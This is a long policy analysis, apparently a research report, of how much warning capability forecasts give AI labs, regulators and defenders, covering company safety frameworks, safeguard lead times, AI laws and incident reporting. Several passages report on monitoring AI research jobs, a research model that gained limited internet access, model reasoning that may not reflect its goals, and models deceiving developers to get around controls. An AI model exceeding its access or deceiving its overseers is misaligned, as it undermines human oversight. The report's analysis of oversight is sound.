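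| The regulator, for misuse of the public service | 1 May | 7 October | 5.2 months |
| Hospital defenders, for misuse of open weights | 1 May | 22 April next year | 11.7 months |

The lab gets the warning first but has the least time to act on it. If the regulator is also responsible for what happens inside the lab, its deadline moves to 7 July and its lead time falls to 2.2 months. The defenders also have 2.2 months if someone steals the weights on the day training ends. If open models catch up in three months, which is roughly how long they take on general tests, the defenders have 8.2 months.

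An error in the forecast also matters most to the lab. If the true multiple is two, the ability arrives about three months earlier, which shortens everyone's lead time by the same amount. The lab then has 1.1 months, the regulator 2.1 and the defenders 8.6. The lab loses almost three-quarters of its lead time and the defenders about a quarter.

The lead times shrink further if outsiders make the forecast. Suppose the lab released the reference model on 1 April, three months after finishing it, and independent researchers needed the same four months to run and write up their experiments. Everyone would first see the forecast on 1 August. The regulator would have 2.2 months' warning of the public release, and the defenders would have 8.7 months' warning of the open weights. But the lab's staff would already have been using the new model for more than three weeks.

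## Company safety margins written in compute multiples

Starting in 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework that called for new tests for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor, between two and six. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year (fivefold from training compute and threefold from better algorithms), it reaches those factors in three to eight months. Companies can put some safeguards in place within an hour, but other safeguards have taken more than a year and a half.

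### How the margin works

A developer can't test a model at every moment of its training, so the model could cross a capability threshold between two tests. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), the first framework of this kind, gave three reasons why continuous testing is impractical: developers train models in discrete sizes, a half-trained model takes effort to test, and a serious test probably requires fine-tuning.

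To avoid training a model past a capability threshold before tests caught it, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger a warning while still a factor of six in effective compute below the threshold. This buffer was larger than the fourfold interval so that training could continue during the tests.

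After an alarm, Anthropic's next step depended on which safeguards were ready. The company groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and its models were then at ASL-2. ASL-3 added stronger barriers to misuse and protection against theft of the model weights by criminals and other non-state attackers. If the ASL-3 security measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. Otherwise, it promised to pause. If a model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

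In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alarm at one test and grows by the full interval before the next. Call the buffer B, the test interval I, the yearly growth in effective compute G, and the time that testing takes τ. The time left between the test result and the threshold, in years, is then

$$t = \frac{\ln (B/I)}{\ln G} - \tau$$

If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a sixfold buffer with tests at every fourfold increase leaves 1.8 months before the buffer runs out, or about 24 days after a month of testing. Anthropic's three-month rule raises this to 3.9 months, because effective compute only about doubles in three months at this rate, so the calendar test comes before the fourfold one.

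Compute can grow much faster within a single training run than on the yearly trend. Suppose a lab spends six months training a model with ten times its predecessor's compute, using the same methods. The run passes the old model's compute after 18 days and reaches four times that amount 55 days later, while the same fourfold increase takes six months on the trend. If the old model had fallen just short of the alarm, the lab would start testing at the fourfold mark and get the result a month later, at 5.7 times. It would then have about six days before the threshold, enough time to pause but do little else. Anthropic noted that a half-trained model may perform worse than expected for its compute, in which case the lab would have somewhat longer.

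### The test intervals in months

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had the shortest compute interval between tests. OpenAI would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. The framework set no fixed buffer, but its safeguards applied if a model had reached a given risk level or if OpenAI forecast that one would, because measures such as hardening security "require adequate lead time to implement".

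OpenAI illustrated how a forecast was supposed to work with a scenario in which staff discover a better prompting technique, update their scaling estimates, and project that a model will reach "critical" hacking ability, the highest risk level, within six months, when its training ends. OpenAI then stops developing that model until it has sufficient safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, had the longest compute interval between tests. The company aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would choose tests that it was confident a model would pass while still more than a sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, away from a threshold. If a model passed and the safeguards weren't ready, Google DeepMind would pause development or deployment,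 or add other protocols such as more precise tests.

Here the buffer equals the interval between tests, so in the worst case the compute rule leaves no time between the alarm and the threshold. A model could fall just short of the alarm at one test and reach the threshold by the next. On a steady trend, the three-month rule prevents this because the sixfold buffer lasts 7.9 months. The rule doesn't prevent it when the gains come from fine-tuning, because the buffer and the interval are then both three months.

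In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic kept the fourfold step but measured it by performance on automated tests in risky subjects. Either that step or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements triggered a full round of testing, which the company wanted to finish within about a month. Anthropic counted the improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure their effect.

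The table shows how many months after one full test the next is due under each compute rule, if the company's newest model keeps up with the stated growth. These figures are calculated, not given by the companies.

| Compute multiple | Framework | 15× a year | 35× a year | 225× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | OpenAI, 2023 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Anthropic, 2023 and 2025 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
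| 6 | Google DeepMind, 2024 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The last column assumes 35-fold growth a year instead of fifteenfold. This is Anthropic's rough estimate for 2018 to 2024, from a footnote to the acceleration threshold it then used. It multiplies 4.2-fold growth in compute by 2.8-fold from algorithms and an informal threefold from post-training. The rate is probably too fast for the fourfold trigger, since the policy covered post-training gains separately with the six-month rule. Without those gains, the rate is 11.8-fold a year and a fourfold rise takes 6.7 months.

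At fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute, Anthropic's two triggers from 2025 nearly coincide, and at sixteenfold they would fall on the same day. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the three-month rule takes effect before the compute trigger if growth is below about 1,300-fold a year. Under Anthropic's original rules, it does so below 256-fold. At fifteenfold growth, all three companies' first frameworks therefore called for a test about every three months, although their compute multiples were two, four and six. The multiples matter more when compute increases in jumps than when it grows steadily.

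Sudden post-training gains are harder to catch. Epoch AI's central estimate was that the first reasoning models gained as much as they would have from ten times more pretraining compute, which is larger than any of these margins. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, so such a gain might not have counted towards the fourfold trigger, and the calendar trigger could have been months away. The executive in charge of the policy could order a test sooner. OpenAI's rule about "major" algorithmic breakthroughs might have applied at once, though the company didn't define the term.

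### What replaced the fixed multiples

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 and lengthened the three-month interval to six. It said that testing every three months had pushed its teams to run frequent tests instead of making the tests more thorough and improving their methods. It also said that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Staff would instead forecast informally how much scores might rise before the next round of tests. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step until ASL-3 was ready.

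The forecasting research supports Anthropic's doubts about the buffer. Snell and colleagues still counted a forecast as a success when it was off by about a factor of three in compute. With an error that size, a buffer meant to be sixfold could be twofold or eighteenfold, which is 3.1 or 12.8 months at fifteenfold annual growth. But outsiders could at least convert the sixfold commitment into months and compare it with the time that safeguards take.

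The third version of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, also drops the fourfold trigger. Under version 3.4, from July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model that only its staff use, it publishes the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly.

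The 30-day rule could improve the warning outsiders get. Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model 15 weeks before the public did. With a similar lead, an analysis published 30 days after staff began using a model would give about 11 weeks' notice of its public release. However, the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, which may be after staff begin using the model, so the notice could be shorter.

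If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it rises 3.9-fold in six months, so the longest allowed gap between risk reports covers about as much growth as the old fourfold step. If progress doubled in pace, a fourfold rule would call for a test after about three months, while a six-month gap between reports would cover fifteenfold growth. Anthropic can report more often, but the policy doesn't require it to do so as progress accelerates, except through the separate analyses of individual models.

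The larger change is to what Anthropic promises to do if safeguards are late. It had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It now argues that one developer's pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the more careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore presents some of the strongest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its competitors at that level have strong protections that it hasn't matched.

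In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund give another reason for the change. The company had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have forced it into very costly safeguards or a pause. They think the loss of the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

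Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic's new policy as they studied it. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They prefer openness about those limits to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. That is a reasonable view of the company's honesty, but planners have still lost a promised pause that would have stopped the company's own progress towards a threshold until the safeguards were ready, however long they took.

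Google DeepMind no longer gives a fixed multiple either. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" slightly below each critical level to flag when a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. The company does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google. It may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the existing buffer. This is more flexible than a fixed sixfold rule, but outsiders can't calculate how many months of warning it gives.

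The same version adds "tracked capability levels", which mark abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) write in the updated text of *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that these levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner. A lower level might also be an early signal for a higher one in the same field. The framework doesn't specify how much effective compute separates the two, so nobody outside the company can estimate the time between them.

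OpenAI replaced its beta document with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025, and was rewriting the framework again in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the existing text dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were still theoretical.

### How long the safeguards have taken

Anthropic's ASL-3 measures are the best-documented case of safeguards that take a long time to put in place. In September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it was preparing them, that they would take substantial effort and investment, and that it might need them within a year or two. It activated them 20 months later, on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons.

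If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it rises about 90-fold in 20 months. A company that waited for an alarm before starting this work would need a 90-fold buffer, not a sixfold one. Anthropic avoided the problem by starting early, based on a rough judgement about when it would need the measures. The 20 months are only an approximate response time, because some of the security work had begun before September 2023 and some of the protections may have been ready before a model needed them.

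ASL-3 takes time partly because it requires staff and organisational changes as well as software. Anthropic expected that meeting the security standard would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks. The standard also required outside audits, controls on suppliers and limits on which staff could access the model weights.

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic also narrowed the standard to exclude theft by insiders with regular access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic argued that the weapons scenarios behind the threshold involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) than from theft. Even if this is right, the change left the company less to complete by the deadline, so the 20 months measure the time needed to meet the narrower standard.

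The times from OpenAI's experience in 2026 are much shorter. After a security incident involving its models and the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately paused some research use of its frontier models, in particular runs that could execute code or reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it hardened and attacked its own research systems and extended its monitoring. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

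OpenAI took longer to put stronger security in place than to decide to pause work. On 7 August, it determined that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking ability, and it required monitoring for all use of the model with tools. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs remained paused because engineers had not finished moving them to more secure systems. OpenAI had six months' notice of a critical ability in the 2023 scenario, but with Astra it was responding to preliminary evidence about a model it was already training and testing.

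OpenAI also introduced a rule for stopping individual jobs. Its monitoring system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the job if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Stopping a job quickly also depends on noticing the problem, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its actual goals, though the monitors also examine the model's internal activity and tool use.

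OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company writes that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

The table compares these times with the growth in effective compute that would take place meanwhile at fifteenfold a year.

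| Measure | Time | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a suspicious job, OpenAI | Up to 1 hour after detection | Almost none |
| Making research systems safe enough to resume some training, OpenAI | 2 weeks | 1.1× |
| A full round of tests, Anthropic | About 1 month | 1.25× |
| Putting a first safety framework into practice, Google DeepMind's plan | About 8 months | 6× |
| ASL-3 protections, Anthropic | 20 months | 90× |

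A fourfold margin easily covers the measures in the first three rows, but it covers those in the last two only if the company started work well before the alarm. A pause can make up the difference, because the company's own next model gets no closer to the threshold while the pause lasts. But pausing gives no extra time against a competitor's model, which is the reason Anthropic cites for no longer promising to pause.

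OpenAI's pauses weaken that argument a little, since a leading developer stopped some of its most important training without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But each pause lasted about two weeks, and OpenAI wrote that the August security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pauses are therefore poor evidence that a company would stop for the many months that something like ASL-3 could take. Axios reports that Anthropic believes its own safeguards prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause, and that neither company is stopping development altogether.

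Companies have more control over the deadline for some safeguards than for others. A developer that needs more time for protections against public misuse can postpone the release, but if it needs more time to protect the model against theft, it has to slow or stop training.

No one knows how long the strongest security would take to build. RAND, a research organisation, ranks protection for model weights by level, and level 4 would guard against theft by states. Anthropic once planned to require level 4 for its more dangerous models but now recommends it for the whole industry. Google DeepMind likewise says the whole field must adopt it for AI that can fully automate AI research. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says that standards such as level 5 aren't currently possible. No compute multiple in any of the frameworks would give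 enough warning to meet those standards, because a company needs research breakthroughs as well as time.

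## How long governments take to act

A government that already has the power it needs can act as fast as a company. When the US government told Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026, Anthropic did so within hours. But the EU took more than five years to get from proposing its AI Act to being able to fine developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Response time depends heavily on how much of the law, guidance and staff a government has in place before a warning arrives.

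### Fast and slow kinds of response

In January 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a formal investigation of the social network X over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it used the Digital Services Act, an existing law on online platforms. A ban specifically on AI systems that produce such images applied only from 2 December, about ten months later. The existing law let the Commission start sooner, but opening an investigation doesn't remove any images, so it did not necessarily bring a remedy sooner.

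Responses that need no new law are also easy to undo. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the government about ongoing or planned work on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Heim and Koessler describe. President Trump revoked it when he took office in January 2025, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article. The Commerce Department had been writing a rule under an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to require these reports regularly. It proposed the rule in September 2024, more than ten months after the order, but never finished it.

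Guidance can take most of a year even though it doesn't need a parliamentary vote. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's broad duties, took nine months to draft. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties applied. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) followed on 18 July. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the experts who chaired the code's drafting asked for a way to make emergency updates that take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases.

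Building a body that can test models takes longer. The Commission set up its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). When the office gained its full powers over those models 30 months later, it was still recruiting, as Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports, and its panel of 60 independent experts had only recently met for the first time. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030. A regulator may therefore have the legal right to examine a model before it has enough people to do it.

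International agreements vary most in how long they take, because a statement of principles takes much less negotiation than binding duties. The UK announced the first AI Safety Summit in June 2023, and 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit that November. The declaration recognised serious risks from advanced AI but created no enforceable duties.

The UK is now seeking a more specific agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Agreement by the end of 2027 would come about a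 year after Burnham's call, but conditions are less favourable than in 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that international meetings have shifted their focus from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption.

Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter in December 2026. A parliamentary committee called for such a bill in September. If Parliament waited for a compact at the end of 2027 and then moved as fast as California did with its own law, legal duties in Britain would start around the end of 2028.

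| Response | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Using an existing power | Removal of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Hours |
| Writing a code | EU code for general-purpose models, 2025 | 9 months of drafting |
| Making rules under an existing law | US reporting rule, 2023–25 | Over 10 months to a proposal, never finished |
| Passing a new law | EU and three American states | 11 months to over 5 years |
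| Building a testing body | EU AI Office, 2024–26 | 30 months to full powers |
| Reaching an international agreement | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 5 months, without enforceable duties |

### From proposal to enforcement

Estimates of how long a law took can differ by years because people count different stages. In the next table, passage means formal adoption in the EU and the governor's signature in the American states. Effect means the date the duties start to apply. The last stage ends when a regulator can penalise a developer for breaching those duties. All figures are in months.

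| Law | Proposal to passage | Passage to effect | Effect to enforcement powers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 37.8 | 13.6 | 12.0 | 63.4 |
| California, SB 53 | 8.7 | 3.1 | None | 11.8 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 9.5 | 12.4 | None | 21.9 |
| Illinois, SB 315, first duties | 5.0 | 5.9 | None | 10.9 |
| Illinois, SB 315, frameworks and audits | 5.0 | 17.9 | None | 22.9 |

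The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and Council adopted it on 13 June 2024. It entered into force that August. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers added the rules for these models during the negotiations, so counting from the 2021 proposal overstates how long those rules took, although a separate bill would have had to go through the whole legislative process.

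Developers had to comply from August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine them until August 2026, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission says it used that year to collect information and discuss compliance with developers, and it still prefers to try such discussions first. It can now also demand access to a model, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover, or make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On 4 December 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, four months after its powers began and 16 months after the duties did. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before August 2025, according to the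 Society for Computers and Law's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*.

The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. Its rules for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, explains that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. The Commission proposed the regulation in November 2025, and the EU adopted it on 8 July 2026. The EU can therefore change a law in about eight months when a deadline is close, at least when the main change is to allow more time.

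California took almost two years to bring SB 53 into force, counting from an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 53 alone took about a year. Wiener introduced it in January 2025, Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature also narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025) lists some of the cuts, including a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and the attorney general's power to adjust a definition by regulation. The second cut affects response time because updating that definition now takes another law.

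In New York, much of the delay came after the legislature had voted. It passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after the bill's introduction, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that her approval depended on amendments the legislature had not yet passed. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, so developers had the final text only nine months before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules, a kind of flexibility that California removed.

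Illinois acted fastest. SB 315 began in January 2025 as a technical change to a lending law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that senators filed new text on AI on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill ten days later by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July, eight weeks after the AI text was filed. The table gives five months, measured from February, when a senator filed a separate bill with the same name. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law as modelled largely on California's and New York's, so Illinois also saved time by using other states' work.

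Although the vote was quick, the law's duties take effect in stages. Large developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the duties to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors begin a year later. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of each audit within 30 days of receiving it. The public will therefore see the first required audits in 2028 at the earliest, about two years after the bill was introduced.

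### Notice before a capability exists

These laws can also lengthen the warning by helping governments learn about models sooner. The EU has the clearest such rule. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵-operation threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers usually know early because, according to a recital of the Act on a Future of Life Institute website, they have to allocate computing power before training starts.

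Suppose a developer begins a six-month run that will use 10²⁷ operations. It knows on the first day that the model will cross the threshold, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks, about five and a half months before training ends. Even if the developer didn't know in advance, the run would cross the threshold on the second day.

This gives the Commission early notice of a training run, but the Commission still has to work out what the model might be able to do. The threshold no longer helps much with that, because every new frontier model now triggers a notice, whether or not it brings a dangerous ability. GPT-4 passed the threshold in 2023, and by the time the duties began, Grok 4 had used about 50 times the threshold amount of compute. California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and Grok 4 used about five times that.

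The EU and Illinois count compute from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators leave out compute used after pretraining, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining and developers repeat it many times. The growth of reinforcement learning has since weakened that argument. If Grok 4's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pretraining, as xAI's chart suggested, leaving it out would have halved the count.

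The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks developers for a forecast, which no threshold does. Companies that sign up must sort at least some serious risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They must give the AI Office the unredacted framework containing these estimates within five business days of confirming it.

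A company developing its first model above the threshold must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. In the six-month example, the AI Office would have the estimates by about the seventh week of training, more than four months before the model was finished. An established developer already has a framework and may review it only once a year unless something important changes, so its estimate could be older than the whole warning period of a fourfold forecast. The code also lets companies keep most of the framework private. According to METR's comparison of these rules, signatories have to publish a summary only if it helps to assess or reduce the risks, so hospitals and software companies may never see the dates.

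The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. This could give the state a different kind of early notice, of an ability that already exists but that the public cannot yet use. If staff had a model 15 weeks before the public, as with Anthropic's Mythos, a quarterly summary would reach the state at least once before release, though it would cover the new model only if the developer had already assessed it. The law keeps the summaries confidential.

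Outsiders can learn from a published framework what a company plans to do at a capability threshold, but not necessarily when a model will reach it. The public transparency reports that Illinois requires may come out on the day a model is released, too late for anyone who has to prepare beforehand.

### Notice after something has happened

The shortest deadlines in these laws start only after an incident. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. New York also allows 72 hours, and California allows 15 days. Under the EU code, developers have 2 to 15 days depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).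 They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

A 72-hour deadline therefore limits how long a company can keep quiet after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't measure how far ahead a government can see. The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. In Illinois, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. If thieves copied the weights but hadn't yet hurt anyone with them, the developer might not have to report the theft, even though defenders would urgently need to know about it.

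One reporting category comes closer to a warning because nobody has to be hurt first. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul first signed also covered events that merely increased the risk of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*.

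| Duty | When the authority hears | What has happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice of a large model | Within two weeks of the developer knowing it will cross the threshold | Training may have barely begun |
| EU code's timeline estimates | Within five business days of the company confirming its framework | The ability may be months or years away |
| Illinois summaries on internal models | Every three months, or on another schedule | Staff may already use the model |
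| Incident reports in New York and Illinois | Within 72 hours | Harm or another reportable event |
| Incident reports in California | Within 15 days | Harm or another reportable event |

An incident report can still give others advance notice. If a developer reports an attack by its newest model, other companies and the people who defend hospital networks can learn about the ability before open models have it, but only if the state passes the information on. The Illinois law allows officials to send reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but exempts the reports from public records requests. The state's public summary is not due until January 2029.

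### Whether legislation has to start before a forecast

One view is that governments have to start on a law well before anyone can say which dangerous ability AI will have and when, because a forecast that arrives a few months ahead can help officials use an existing law but leaves too little time to pass a new one. Illinois took almost 11 months to get from bill to first duties, even though it could borrow from two other states. A government writing the first law of its kind has no model to copy, and it can't know in advance whether a governor will veto the bill or wait six months to sign it. Political support can also disappear. CSIS describes the US federal government as actively opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

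The opposing view is that governments can shorten the wait with standing powers and conditional rules. The Commission can have a developer withdraw a dangerous model without a new law. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its expert panel, so it could cover a very efficient model trained below the compute threshold. Under the code, companies describe in advance which safeguards each risk tier would require and apply them when a model reaches that tier, so lawmakers don't have to predict when that will happen.

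Guessing wrong also causes problems. Heim and Koessler argue that it isn't obvious whether a compute threshold should be raised or lowered over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include evidence that models above it pose little risk and growth in the number of small developers that can afford to cross it. The chairs of the EU code drafted its safety chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. A threshold that covers many more could impose those requirements on developers they were never meant for. Critics of SB 53 objected more broadly that its requirements could burden developers and slow innovation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

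Flexible rules help only if someone updates them. In the months before enforcement began, MLex reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to revise the 10²⁵ threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that any threshold come with a way to update it and be used only to trigger closer scrutiny. The EU can follow that advice without passing a new law, so the delay there comes from making the decision.

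Governments have the strongest reason to start early on powers that would be useful whichever ability arrives first, such as access to information, the right to test a model and the right to order its withdrawal. They need to pass the laws and hire the staff for these powers before an emergency. They have more reason to wait when a rule targets one ability. For example, a government that expects AI to help people make pathogens might tighten checks on DNA orders, but this would do nothing against software attacks. It needs some evidence about which ability is coming before it imposes such a rule.

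Under a conditional rule, someone still has to decide that the condition has been met, and the developer usually has the best evidence. If a company can delay that decision by disputing a test result, the rule may start too late even if it takes effect immediately after the decision.

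## Calculating the warning that remains

A regulator that needs nine months to write a code of practice has to know whether a forecast leaves nine months. The answer depends on six numbers:

$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln N - \ln P}{\ln g + \ln a}, \qquad W = t - s + e$$

Here t is the arrival time in months, N is the compute multiple, and P is any one-off post-training gain that the forecast left out. The yearly growth factors for training compute and algorithmic efficiency are g and a. W is the usable lead time. The start delay, s, is the number of months from when the frontier matches the reference model to when the decision-maker reads the forecast. The end delay, e, is the number of months between when the first model with the ability finishes training and the event the decision-maker has to be ready for.

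### What the formula assumes

N has to start from the frontier. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most closed models in Costa's audit had no public compute estimate.

The calculation also assumes that growth rates stay constant, and the rates may not be independent of each other. Whitfill and colleagues treat better algorithms as the result of experiments that need computing power. In their model, if compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress does too. With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, a fourfold multiple lasts 6.1 months. It would last 8.7 months if only compute growth halved, and 12.3 months if both did. Whitfill and colleagues call their assumption contestable, since it rules out AI systems speeding up AI research indefinitely without more chips.

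Each gain should appear in only one term. In an Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho gives a personal guess of tenfold efficiency gains for all training. A planner who uses that guess should therefore set P to one. With his 80% interval of 2 to 50, a fourfold multiple would last between 3.0 and 7.2 months.

Finally, the formula assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed and changes nothing else. Snell and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether models with a very different design, or models trained by distillation, have the same abilities at the same pretraining loss. If they don't, the predicted point of emergence is wrong for those models.

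A negative arrival time usually means that the ability may already exist. But if it is negative because P is larger than N, the correct arrival time is zero, since nobody could have used the gain before someone discovered it.

### Four multiples in three scenarios

The table gives arrival times in months, assuming no unexpected post-training gain. Each time runs from when the frontier matches the reference model to when a developer finishes training the first model with the ability. These are scenarios, and the columns are not equally likely.

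| Compute multiple N | 5× a year: compute grows, methods stay fixed | 15× a year: compute 5×, efficiency 3× | 81× a year: doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (shortest reach in Snell and colleagues' tests) | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 (close to their longest) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| 6 (largest margin in a company framework) | 13.4 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 (OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4) | 51.5 | 30.6 | 18.9 |

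The last column comes from Anthropic's example, in which ninefold yearly growth becomes 81-fold when the pace of progress doubles. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, which makes this scenario worth planning for. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence behind its assessment had several plausible interpretations.

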